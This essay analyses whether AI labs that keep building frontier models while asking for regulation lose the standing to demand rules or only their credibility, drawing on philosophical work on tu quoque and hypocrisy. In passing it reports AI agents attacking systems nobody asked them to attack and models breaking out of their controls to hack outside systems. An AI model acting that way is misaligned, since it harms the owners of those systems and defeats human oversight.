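# Does Hypocrisy Cost an AI Lab the Standing to Demand Regulation, or Only Its Credibility?

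## The accusation against AI labs and the three conclusions drawn from it

In 2026 the heads of several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems asked governments to regulate their work, while the companies kept building. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, figure most in the dispute. This report calls each a *racing lab*, meaning a company that keeps developing more capable AI while asking for binding rules that would restrain all developers, including itself. *Binding rules* are laws that an authority enforces on every developer, unlike voluntary commitments, which a company can drop when they become inconvenient.

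Critics with very different politics call this hypocrisy, but they draw different conclusions from it. Some conclude that the case for regulation is bad, some that these companies have no right to make it, and others that nobody should take the companies' word. People often conflate these conclusions, sometimes in a single sentence, although each needs its own evidence.

### The calls for rules, and what the companies did meanwhile

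Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the best known of the calls on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers had to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He had been persuaded by two developments. Since the summer, AI systems had been doing more of the work of building their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access inside each company, whom Anthropic promised to admit even if its rivals did not; common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries; and coordination with authoritarian governments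 as far as possible. He added that pacing did not mean halting the training of models.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly endorsed the idea, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules three days before the essay, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). By the end of the month, both chief executives had said publicly that the most advanced American models needed regulation and independent testing before release, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*.

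On 30 November Amodei turned from slowing down to legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rests his proposed law on five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) set out in some detail:

1. *Risk assessment.* A developer would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when it begins to train the model and when it first uses it internally, as well as when it releases it to the public. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
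2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or outside bodies that they license, would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The authorities could block a release, and also training or internal use, under a defined procedure.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company would have to give independent evaluators the near-employee access that Anthropic had promised in September.
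4. *A speed limit on self-improvement.* A developer would wait some 60 to 90 days before using a markedly more capable model to improve the next generation, and the regulator could lengthen the wait.
5. *Pacing the frontier.* Where a model reaches a given level of capability and its safeguards do not match that level, the authorities could stop its training or deployment.

Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and existing liability to stay as it is, so that a company that complied with the statute could still be liable for carelessness. On paper, he is asking for more than light regulation. The speed limit and the pacing rule would slow Anthropic along with everyone else.

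The accusation also rests on what the companies did over the same months. In September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. TechRadar notes that these launches came before Amodei's essay, but also that none of the companies backing him had named a forthcoming model that it would hold back. Anthropic released two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November. The Bulgarian outlet Actualno notes in *Страх от загуба на контрол* that both firms kept releasing frontier models on the ground that they meant to moderate the pace, not to stop. Both also showed some restraint. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models for a time, and Anthropic delayed training its next one by at least six weeks.

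The accusation also concerns money. Anthropic filed for a public share offering on 26 October. The Korea Times' *Anthropic files for potentially biggest IPO ever despite CEO's AI risk warning* (2026) contrasted the filing with Amodei's call to slow down and noted that the proceeds could give the company enormous resources to expand faster. The company raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and was valued at about $2 trillion by the end of its first day of trading on 19 November. After the offering, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident in its systems and would not bend to business or political pressure, in a message that appears in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

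### The charge and the companies' answer

Two politicians made the most quoted versions of the accusation. On 14 September the American vice president, JD Vance, told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them". He said it looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse" and advised caution. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* notes that he named no company and did not explain what hidden aims the companies might have. He also acknowledged that AI carries risks.

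Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, was more specific. Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding the Bag'* quotes at length from her letter to Amodei of 27 October. In it, she cited a statement in Anthropic's prospectus that advanced AI models could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, and contrasted it with the share sale: "At the same time, Anthropic is planning the largest IPO in history." She argued that so much public capital would speed up the technology the company was warning about. She also quoted Amodei's September essay against him, including its remark that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. The prospectus alone might be weak evidence of the company's convictions, because firms have legal reasons to tell investors about everything that could go wrong.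 Anthropic's registration statement has more than 90 pages on such risks, by the count in Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

The companies respond first by pointing to their competitors. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that nobody should trust large technology firms to regulate themselves, since "the defection of one company" would be enough to endanger the public even if all the rest behaved perfectly. He doubts the value of *unilateral restraint*, which means slowing or stopping alone, without assurance that rivals will do the same. On this view, if a careful developer withdrew, less careful ones would take over the work, or in the worst case authoritarian states would. A law that binds everyone removes this problem, so a lab can sincerely want the law and still decline to act as though it were already in force.

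Amodei also stays in the field because he believes a leading company can pull its competitors towards better practice, which he calls a race to the top. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and those firms then take more interest in the practice. He acknowledges "a real tension", because a company has more pull when it is in front, but being in front also accelerates everybody. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as an admission that Anthropic races towards superintelligence in order to run the race to the top as well, and that it thereby draws its rivals into both.

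Mowshowitz also tests the coordination defence by asking whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If fear of rivals were Amodei's only reason for going on, he ought to say yes. But he also argues that the benefits of AI are great, and he thinks that developers can build it safely (he says the company would stop if he came to believe otherwise). He is therefore asking for development at a pace that law controls, which is a milder demand than asking the world to stop building while he continues. Any inconsistency between his demand and his conduct has to be measured against that milder demand.

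Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying out a wait of 14 days on itself, less than a quarter of the shortest period he asks for. He presents this as a first step, and perhaps it is, but Anthropic does not yet meet the standard he recommends for everyone. Senator Bernie Sanders holds the companies to a stricter standard, their own earlier promises, which a lab may fall well short of even if it does tolerably well by the standard it wants enacted. Writing to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, he recalled that OpenAI had said in 2025 that it would "halt further development" if its systems reached a critical level of capability before strong safeguards were in place, and he told all three men to "stand by your words".

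### Hypocrisy, tu quoque, standing and credibility

As a first definition, *hypocrisy* is holding others to a standard that one knowingly fails to meet or does not apply to oneself. The word "knowingly" matters because a man who criticizes his colleagues for interrupting, without noticing that he interrupts more than any of them, is at fault but not obviously a hypocrite.

Yaure (2025), in *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter?*, summarises a distinction that the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen draws for such cases. Hypocrisy concerns the blamer's belief that he has the same fault as the person he blames, while *tu quoque* (Latin for "you too") concerns his actually having it. The interrupter has the fault but doesn't believe he does. Someone who condemns cheats while wrongly supposing that he cheated in an examination years ago has only the belief. Lippert-Rasmussen holds that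 either the belief or the fault undermines a person's position as a blamer. Outside this distinction, "tu quoque" usually means the reply "you do it too", which answers a criticism or a demand by pointing at the speaker's own conduct. The term has that meaning from here on.

The distinction leaves room for dispute when applied to a racing lab. Anthropic certainly goes on developing frontier models, and Amodei includes his own company among those that must slow down. It is less clear whether he believes that Anthropic shares the fault he finds in the industry. He admits to mistakes, and to incidents at Anthropic that resembled OpenAI's. But he describes continued building as the right policy under the circumstances, and a person who thinks his conduct is justified does not believe that he is failing his own standard. His critics will answer that he has talked himself into this view. How true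 the charge is therefore depends on the standard one picks and on what a few executives privately think. The question here is what follows if one grants the charge.

*Moral standing* is the status that entitles a particular person to blame someone or make a demand of them, and it is separate from whether what the person says is true. People invoke it when they ask "Who are you to blame me?" Yaure compares challenging someone's standing to challenging a court's jurisdiction, which is a separate question from whether the court's verdict is correct and its sentence proportionate. Many philosophers accept a *nonhypocrisy condition*, under which a person has standing to blame someone for breaking a norm only if the blame is not hypocritical with respect to that norm. Yaure is sceptical that standing matters in itself. He thinks we ask about it because it gives us indirect evidence of whether the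 blame is accurate and proportionate.

*Credibility* is how far a hearer is justified in believing something because a particular speaker says it, given the speaker's sincerity, competence and interests. A fraud may therefore persuade many people and have no credibility in this sense.

### Three conclusions from one cigarette

Suppose that Anna smokes. She tells her friend Ben to give up cigarettes because they cause lung cancer, and she also supports a ban on smoking in bars. Ben points at the cigarette in her hand. He might mean any of three things:

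1. The argument fails. Her smoking shows that the reasons for quitting, or for the ban, are no good.
2. The speaker may not make it. Whatever the reasons are worth, Anna is not the person to press them on him.
3. Nobody should believe the speaker. Ben should not accept what Anna tells him on her say-so.

Small changes to the story can make any one of these conclusions true and the other two false. Suppose Anna is a lifelong non-smoker, honest and usually well informed, who has misread a study and warns Ben that a single cigarette will take a year off his life. Her argument fails, but she has every right to raise the matter, and Ben was justified in trusting her until he checked.

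Now suppose she smokes twenty cigarettes a day and cites mortality figures that Ben can look up himself. The figures are correct, and she is open about her habit, so she has given him no reason to think she is a liar. If anything is wrong, it is that she of all people is reproaching him.

She might instead be a non-smoker who sells nicotine patches and tells him that hers work better than any others. She practises what she preaches, and as an old friend she surely has the standing to tell him to quit, which is good advice. Her claim about the patches is still not very credible, because she profits if he believes it. A speaker can therefore lose credibility without being a hypocrite.

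Anna's support for the ban is a little different from her advice to Ben. She may say that she would gladly quit if bars were smoke-free but can't while everyone around her is smoking, which is roughly what the labs say about their rivals. The comparison makes the labs look better than they should in one respect, because Anna's habit endangers mostly herself, whereas a racing lab, by its own account, endangers everybody. It also makes them look worse in another, since nobody else will smoke Anna's share if she quits, while the labs maintain that somebody else would build what they declined to build.

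All three conclusions appear in the public quarrel, though usually mixed together. Vance's Trojan horse remark expresses a suspicion about motive, so it bears on credibility. He grants that AI has risks, and his suspicion doesn't imply that the argument for regulating it is unsound. Karolis Kaciulis, an engineer at the security company Surfshark quoted by TechRadar, claims both that warnings about threats to humanity can amount to a "marketing move" and that the threat itself is "fictional". Only the second claim bears on the argument, and evidence about marketing could not establish it. The complaint about standing is harder to find stated plainly. TechRadar comes closest when it remarks that companies which really think development is too fast already control their own schedules. Even this could mean either "put your own house in order before you ask for laws" or "you cannot really mean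 it".

Warren's position does not fit neatly with any of the three conclusions. She does not count the share sale against the case for regulation. On the eve of the listing, Common Dreams reports, she demanded that Congress "act quickly to put in place safeguards on advanced AI development". She accepts Anthropic's warning of catastrophe and bases her letter on it, but in the same letter she finds it hard to trust the industry's safety tests, after models from several companies, including Anthropic, had broken out of their controls and hacked outside systems. These views are consistent, because someone can have good grounds to believe a company's admission of a danger but poor grounds to believe its assurance that the danger is under control.

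## Whether the speaker's conduct bears on the argument for regulation

If Ben sees Anna smoking and concludes that smoking is harmless, he commits what logic textbooks call a *fallacy of relevance*. His premise is true, but it does not support his conclusion. Cigarettes cause cancer because of what smoke does to lungs, regardless of Anna's habits. If a doctor who had never smoked repeated Anna's argument word for word, each premise would be as true or false as before, so Anna's smoking cannot be a flaw in the argument.

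The same check works on the case for regulating AI, because people who build no AI make that case too. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. They go much further than Amodei but share his worry about losing control, and it is hard to see how Anthropic's release schedule could make Casar wrong.

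### When hypocrisy is relevant after all

The philosopher Trudy Govier doubted that people often reason as badly as the textbooks suppose. Govier (1981), in *Worries About Tu Quoque as a Fallacy*, agreed that "he doesn't follow his principle, so the principle is false" is a blatant fallacy. But she also noticed that a lecture from someone who ignores his own advice provokes a gut reaction close to rage, even in philosophers, and she wondered whether there was something in it. She suggested that critics usually mean something like this:

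1. A advocates a principle, P.
2. A does not follow P.
3. So A does not take P seriously.
4. So nobody else need take A's advocacy of P seriously.
5. So if people have a reason to follow P, they are not at present getting it from A.

Govier's best example comes from Calgary, where the city's outdoor workers went on strike for seven weeks in 1978. They settled for a raise of about 8%, after aldermen had told them that wages must stay low to control inflation. A year later the same aldermen voted themselves a 48% raise. The workers were furious, but as Govier reads them, they found it hard to accept a call for restraint from those aldermen and were not claiming that inflation didn't matter. Their complaint doesn't undermine an *independent reason* for restraint, meaning one that holds no matter who gives it.

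Govier admits that none of these steps is deductively valid, and that the move from 3 to 4 rests on assumptions about trust and integrity that need examining. If she is right about what people usually mean, it is doubtful that textbooks should list tu quoque as a fallacy. In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, David Hitchcock argues that a fallacy has to be a move that is always mistaken and that people make fairly often. The crude version of tu quoque is always mistaken but too rare to qualify, and Govier's version, though common, is sometimes reasonable.

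Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, agrees with the textbooks that the crude tu quoque argument is a fallacy, but lists ways a speaker's conduct can bear on an issue indirectly. The most familiar is as evidence of insincerity. A father who smokes tells his son not to, and the son infers that his father doesn't really believe what he says. People defer to an authority to learn what the authority thinks, so an insincere one is useless to them.

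Aikin puts several conditions on this inference. The lapse must be a habit, since a vegetarian who once gives in to a plate of ribs is weak, not insincere. It must also come at about the same time as the advice, so an atheist need not answer for having been an altar boy thirty years ago. And the circumstances must be similar. A father who sends his child to bed at half past seven and stays up himself has no double standard, because adults need less sleep. A racing lab clearly meets the conditions about habit and timing. Whether it meets the one about circumstances is disputed, since Amodei asks developers to wait under a law that makes everyone wait, and Anthropic is not yet subject to such a law.

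Conduct can also cast doubt on competence. Aikin would not take marriage advice from a man who beats his wife, even if the advice concerned something other than violence. But the conduct has to be related to the subject of the advice. He thinks that the gambling of William Bennett, an American moralist, has little bearing on what Bennett says about honesty. The labs' poor record is certainly related to their argument, because their own models have broken into outside systems. That record may make them bad guides to how models should be controlled, but it is also one of their main pieces of evidence that somebody must control them.

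Both routes also apply when someone else cites the speaker as an authority. If I tell you that the climate is in danger because Al Gore says so, you may answer that Gore flies, and I then have to defend him as an authority or cite another. A senator who relies on Amodei's word likewise has to answer doubts about Amodei.

Aikin thinks a speaker's hypocrisy matters even when he gives an argument that his hearers can examine instead of relying on his word. A speaker who is insincere or incompetent may have picked his evidence selectively or left out the standard objections, and a layman often cannot tell. Aikin therefore calls hypocrisy "meta evidence", meaning evidence about the likely quality of the speaker's arguments. This seems to me his most important point for AI, because the labs control much of what anybody knows about their unreleased models. On 30 November, for example, Anthropic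 disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints a column from the news site Axios, experts noted that the attack would take an impractical amount of computing power. Suspicion of the company is a reason to look for such qualifications, but not a reason to believe the opposite of what it says.

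Christoph Lumer does not accept even this much. In his reply to *Tu quoque arguments, subjunctive inconsistency, and questions of relevance* (Anderson, Aikin and colleagues, 2011), he holds that tu quoque is a legitimate request for coherence but never a good argument. When a speaker's words and deeds clash, one of them should change, but the clash does not show which. A critic who has shown that Anthropic is inconsistent might conclude that it should withdraw its proposals, or that it should stop building AI. I think Lumer is right that the inconsistency alone cannot settle this. Aikin's routes all need a further premise about the speaker or the circumstances, and whether they succeed depends on that premise.

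### The labs' argument, premise by premise

Aikin also describes a route from the speaker's conduct to the impracticability of the proposal. It matters most for the labs, but to judge it one needs their argument in front of one:

1. The capability of AI systems is outrunning the work of making them safe.
2. Competition stops any one firm from slowing down enough by itself.
3. An enforced rule could slow all of them.
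4. The gain from slowing them would exceed the cost.
5. So the legislature should enact the rule.

Nothing in the list mentions how Anthropic or OpenAI behaves. Their behaviour might still be evidence for or against one of the premises.

In September Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm than the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The forecast may well be wrong, but Anthropic's product launches do not show whether it is. If anything, the race between labs slightly supports the forecast, because it is part of why capability is rising so fast. A sceptic can fairly say that the people who know most do not act as though they believe the forecast. Financial Express' *AI's safety reckoning* (2026) asks why safety has come second to speed if those closest to the technology find the risks even remotely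 plausible. That is a reason to doubt the labs' testimony, but not the facts of the incident, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has investigated.

**Competition.** Racing fits this premise, since firms that cannot afford to slow down alone will not slow down alone. But greed would produce the same conduct. Let *T* be the hypothesis that a lab is trapped and would slow down if its rivals had to, *G* the hypothesis that it is greedy and would prefer to carry on in any case, and *R* the observation that it races. By Bayes' rule,

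P(T | R) / P(G | R) = [P(T) / P(G)] × [P(R | T) / P(R | G)].

Both hypotheses make racing almost certain, so the last fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Whether someone already thought the labs were greedy or trapped, the racing gives them almost no reason to change their mind.

The size of the leads between labs is better evidence. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei, in the November essay, called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In September he had said that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Six weeks is about 6 to 12 per cent of that. If his figures are right, a lab that stood still for a whole year would lose its place to its American rivals and probably to Chinese ones,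 and the world would have gained little time. Amodei is an interested party, but outsiders can also compare the models.

If the critics are right that the motive is greed, however, the labs lose their excuse, though their argument for regulation may still hold. It needs only the weaker premise that no firm will slow down enough by itself, whether because it fears its rivals or because it wants money, and the labs' racing is direct evidence for that premise. Aikin calls this kind of reply *tu quoque judo* because the defender uses the accusation's own force against the accuser. He again uses the example of Gore, arguing that if a man with such motivation and means cannot avoid flying, this shows how little governments and industry have done to provide alternatives.

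Financial Express makes the same argument about AI. Its editorial calls the executives' sudden caution ironic and raises the possibility that the cost of the race may partly explain it. It still concludes that the unwillingness of every participant to slow down first "strengthens rather than weakens" the case for enforceable guardrails. But nobody voluntarily follows a pointless rule either, so the firms' unwillingness shows only that slowing them down would take a law. Whether such a law is worth having depends on the premises about danger and cost.

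The labs' racing is not evidence about whether an authority could make them stop. The serious doubts about enforcement concern Chinese developers and government officials. An American statute does not bind Chinese developers, so Amodei also wants stricter export controls on chips. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control the off switch. Greed does matter to enforcement, because greedy firms will look for ways around the rule. Mowshowitz worries that any developer could game the risk reports that Amodei wants to make compulsory, and he points out that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy a Californian law while keeping a separate one for itself. A legislator who distrusts the labs therefore has reason to write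 a stricter law, but little reason to reject regulation altogether.

**Gains and losses.** A lab decides whether to race by weighing its own gains and losses, but this premise is about everyone's, so the lab's decision is weak evidence about whether the premise is true. The lab's position may still distort its estimate of everyone's gains and losses. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry's leaders shape to their own advantage. He argues that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the makers of small, custom models cannot.

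Anderson and colleagues call the suspicion behind this a *subjunctive* tu quoque, an appeal to what the speaker would say in a different position. An example is telling a football fan that he would see how dirty his team plays if he supported another. They think the point is sometimes fair because loyalty distorts judgement. When researchers polled Dartmouth and Princeton fans after a match between the two, each side gave the account most favourable to its own team. Perhaps Anthropic would not want these rules if it were a small company trying to catch up. But a small company's judgement would be no less partial, and as Lumer warns, the person accused can deny that he would think differently. It is easier to work out what compliance would cost a start-up, which requires no opinion about Amodei's motives.

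His hopes for AI challenge this premise more than his conduct does. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and if so, delay could lead to a great many deaths. He answers that the value of a delay depends on how people use the time. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them, but that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. One can dispute this, but whether he is a hypocrite is irrelevant to the dispute.

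### "If it worked, you would already be doing it"

The objection from impracticability is better than the crude tu quoque because it is about the rule itself. Aikin takes it from the conservative writer Peter Schweizer, who asked how liberal prescriptions could work for everyone else if they did not work for the liberals who wrote them. Someone who recommends a plan presumably thinks he should follow it himself. If he has the means to follow it and the plan is meant for circumstances like his, but he regularly fails to follow it, then probably nobody can. And if nobody can follow it, nobody ought to, because "ought" implies "can".

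In Huang and Isaac's *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*, Sacks asks the labs why they need the government when nothing prevents them from slowing down, and suggests that they "agree not to build" superintelligence, AI far more intelligent than humans.

A small example shows where the inference fails. Two labs can each pace themselves or race. If both pace themselves, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. (The numbers are invented, and only their order matters to the labs' predicament.) A lab does better by racing whatever its rival does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. So both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3.

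Suppose a regulator imposes a fine of 2 on any lab that races. Racing then yields 2 against a rival that paces, less than the 3 from pacing, and −1 against a rival that races, less than the 0 from pacing. Both labs therefore pace, so the rule works even though neither lab followed it before it took effect. Neither lab needs to be unselfish to want the rule. Sacks also told the labs to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic. He may be right about that, but it would not show a flaw in the rule.

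Aikin gives the example of a train robbery. If all the passengers rush the robber, they will overpower him, but a passenger who rushes him alone will be shot. A passenger who says "we should all rush him" and stays in his seat is not a hypocrite. The comparison is slightly too generous to the labs, because the seated passenger does nothing to help the robber, whereas each lab speeds up the race by taking part in it. That difference may matter a great deal to how one judges the labs, but the passengers would still succeed if they all rushed the robber.

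The reply depends, however, on restraint hurting a firm that tries it alone and being ineffective. If the payoff for pacing alone were 2 instead of 0, a lab whose rival races would do better to slow down, with or without a law, and the objection would have some force. Senator John Cornyn, one of the labs' opponents, grants their point about rivals. He said that AI developers were free to slow down if they wished, but that America's competitors, including its adversaries, certainly would not, according to SBS's *AI 속도조절"·"양의 탈을 쓴 늑대"…AI 속도 놓고 공방 가열*. This is a reason to doubt that an American rule could restrain everyone, but hardly a reason to expect one company to slow down first.

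Sacks's suggestion is not really unilateral either, since an agreement takes at least two parties. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, already says the leading firms' demands amount to a cartel. He would presumably object more strongly if those firms took Sacks's advice and agreed among themselves how fast to build.

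The collective-action reply does not always excuse the speaker. The investor Warren Buffett said that rich people like him paid too little tax, and some libertarians told him to send the Treasury a cheque. The writer Will Wilkinson called that a lousy argument, for the reasons just given. *Should Libertarians Chide Warren Buffett for Not Sending the Government Money?* argues that Wilkinson would be right if Buffett's point were about effectiveness, but it was about fairness. If a band lets people download its album and asks them to pay what they think it is worth, a fan who thinks it is worth $15 owes the band $15, even if nobody else pays and the band goes broke.

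Most of Amodei's case is about effectiveness, because pacing is meant to gain time and one firm acting alone cannot gain much. But he also writes that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Each company can carry out this duty whatever the others do, so a company that neglected it could not blame its rivals. Its neglect still would not show that the duty did not exist.

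### What a lab can adopt alone

One must therefore judge each of the labs' proposals separately. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* distinguishes voluntary action by companies from government action that binds everyone. For each measure, one should ask how much of its purpose a firm would achieve by adopting it alone, and how much ground the firm would lose to rivals. If the firm would achieve a lot and lose little, its circumstances are the same with or without the law. Aikin's inference then holds: if the firm has not adopted the measure, either it does not believe in the measure or the measure is harder to carry out than the firm claims.

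Risk reports clearly belong here, because a company can assess its own models and publish the results, and the public learns something even if no other company does the same. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) says that Anthropic has begun to assess risks when it trains models and uses them internally, which it wants the law to require. If Anthropic had demanded such assessments of everyone and carried out none itself, Chinese competition would not have explained the omission.

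Access for outside evaluators is another, harder case. According to Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit evaluators and give them offices, access badges and company laptops. Mowshowitz finds that the labs have admitted evaluators but have not let them see everything an employee can, because full access is expensive and exposes trade secrets. To that extent the labs fall short of a standard they could meet without regulation. The shortfall is also evidence about the proposal, since a law requiring the same access would expose the same secrets. Amodei cites as a precedent bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. This suggests that the problem can be solved, but perhaps only by someone with legal powers and a duty of confidentiality.

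A shared limit on pace is at the other extreme. On the same day as Amodei's November essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for common limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans. A lab that observed such a limit alone would give up its position and leave the most capable AI to others, so we can infer almost nothing about whether a lab believes in the limit from its failure to observe it alone. Amodei's point about the single defecting company applies here. He illustrates it with aviation and medicines, according to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026).

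Some of the proposals fall in between. The wait before a new model is allowed to help build its successors gives a company time to study that model, which is useful whatever its rivals do, but it also makes the company lose ground to them. Anthropic's trial, much shorter than the wait it wants from the law, is roughly what one would expect either from a firm that believes in the measure and fears its competitors or from one that wants to look responsible without giving up much.

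Much the same holds for Amodei's fifth principle. According to ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026), he offers legislators a choice between capping the computing power used for AI research and banning models whose capabilities have outgrown their safeguards. He prefers the ban because it rewards companies for improving safety instead of just slowing them down. It is also the version a company can apply to itself, and Anthropic has partly done so. It delayed training its next model to improve security and alignment, and says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. If it goes ahead in January with safeguards it considers inadequate, fear of rivals might explain the decision, but the company would still have gone back on what it said.

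Even when a limit has to be shared, a lab can act alone by publishing the terms on which it would slow down, including which rivals would have to join and which checks it would accept. Competition lawyers might need to review the wording, but the lab would lose almost nothing if the others refused, so a lab that says it is only waiting for them has little excuse for not making the offer.

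## What a blamer loses when standing is lost

A person can have a sound argument and still seem to be the wrong person to make it. G. A. Cohen (2006) was one of the first philosophers to examine this at length, in *Casting the First Stone*. He started from a radio interview in May 2003, in which Zvi Shtauber, Israel's ambassador in London, granted that the Palestinians had some legitimate grievances but said nothing could justify deliberately targeting innocent civilians. Cohen asked whether a spokesman for Israel was in a position to condemn the bombers, though Cohen himself did not defend them.

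Cohen thought that critics can disqualify themselves in two ways. A critic may have done the same sort of thing, in which case the accused can answer "look who's talking". Or he may be involved in the very act he condemns, perhaps because he ordered it or left the other side no better way to pursue a just complaint. In Cohen's view Israel was open to both replies. Later writers turned the point about involvement into a *complicity condition*: one lacks standing to blame someone for a wrong in which one is oneself involved and has not made amends. (Some of them regard complicity as a special case of hypocrisy.)

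Neither reply makes killing civilians less wrong. Cohen, quoted by Yaure, writes that a successful challenge to a critic's standing "achieves its effect without confronting the content of her critic's judgment".

The ambassador had an answer. He had spoken of *deliberate* targeting, and many people think it worse to kill civilians on purpose than to kill them as a foreseen side effect of attacking soldiers. If they are right, a state that kills civilians only as a side effect has not done the same sort of thing as those who target them. Disputes about standing often turn into disputes about which acts are alike.

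*Casting the first stone* (2023), a reply to Cohen that borrows his title, argues that his essay was itself a condemnation of Israel, and that Israel could disregard it because it was motivated by anger rather than a genuine commitment to the values at stake. But anger is poor evidence that he lacked this commitment, since people are often angry about killing because they care about the victims. Even if Cohen had no standing to condemn anybody, his analysis of standing could still be correct.

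### Lab A writes to lab B

A more ordinary case than Cohen's is easier to think about. Lab B releases a powerful model after three days of safety tests, although everyone in the field, including lab B, thinks such a model needs six weeks. The head of lab A writes an indignant open letter to lab B, asking how it dared to put the public at risk for a head start. But last spring lab A released a comparable model after three days of tests, and it has never acknowledged doing so.

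Such a letter could go wrong for reasons unrelated to standing. In *On Losing One's Moral Voice*, Tognazzini uses a story about an unfair academic paper to separate such faults from a lack of standing, and his method works here too. Lab B might not have released the model, or lab A might have only a rumour as evidence. Lab B might already have withdrawn the model and apologised, which would make so much indignation excessive. But suppose lab B did release it, the release was wrong, lab A has good evidence, and the tone fits the offence. Lab B still seems to have a retort, "Who are you to blame us?", and Tognazzini asks what exactly the complaint is.

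Perhaps the letter conveys something false. T. M. Scanlon thinks that blame tells a wrongdoer that his conduct has damaged a relationship. If lab A had already damaged relations between the labs by its own early release, that message is false. Tognazzini objects that lab B would also accuse lab A of saying something false if lab B had a good excuse, so the charge of falsehood cannot be what distinguishes the retort. Eduardo Rivera-López suggests instead that anyone who blames another person implies that he is the better of the two. Snedegar, in *Explaining Loss of Standing to Blame*, raises a similar objection to this view. A false implication would mean that lab B ought to correct it, but would not explain why lab B may refuse to engage with the letter at all.

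### A right, an authority or a show of remorse

Many philosophers say the blamer loses an *entitlement*. On this view, lab A had a moral right to reproach other labs for early releases, and forfeited it by releasing early itself. The letter is then a minor wrong in itself, and lab B can object to it much as a landowner can object to a trespass.

But if lab A has no right to send the letter, it seems to follow that it must not send it, which is harsh when the letter might shame lab B into withdrawing a dangerous model. Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller, who defend the idea of a forfeited right, avoid this conclusion. In a passage Yaure quotes, they write that lack of standing "weighs heavily against" blaming someone but does not settle whether to do it. Lab A may be justified in sending a letter it has no right to send, just as a walker caught in a snowstorm may be justified in breaking into a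 cabin he has no right to enter. But then it is hard to say what the missing right amounts to, beyond one more reason not to send the letter.

Piovarchy (2020), in *Hypocrisy, Standing to Blame and Second‐Personal Authority*, thinks it a mistake to treat standing purely as a moral entitlement. In other settings, standing is a status that enables its holder to do something. A court, for example, need not hear a stranger who sues over somebody else's contract, however polite he is. Piovarchy explains standing to blame using Stephen Darwall's idea of a *second-personal reason*, one that exists only because one person has the authority to make a demand of another. Tognazzini gives the example of telling his four-year-old, with his partner, that everyone has to eat their asparagus. She asked, "Even the neighbors?" The neighbors may have good reasons to eat asparagus, but the parents' demand isn't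 one of them, because the parents have no authority over the neighbors.

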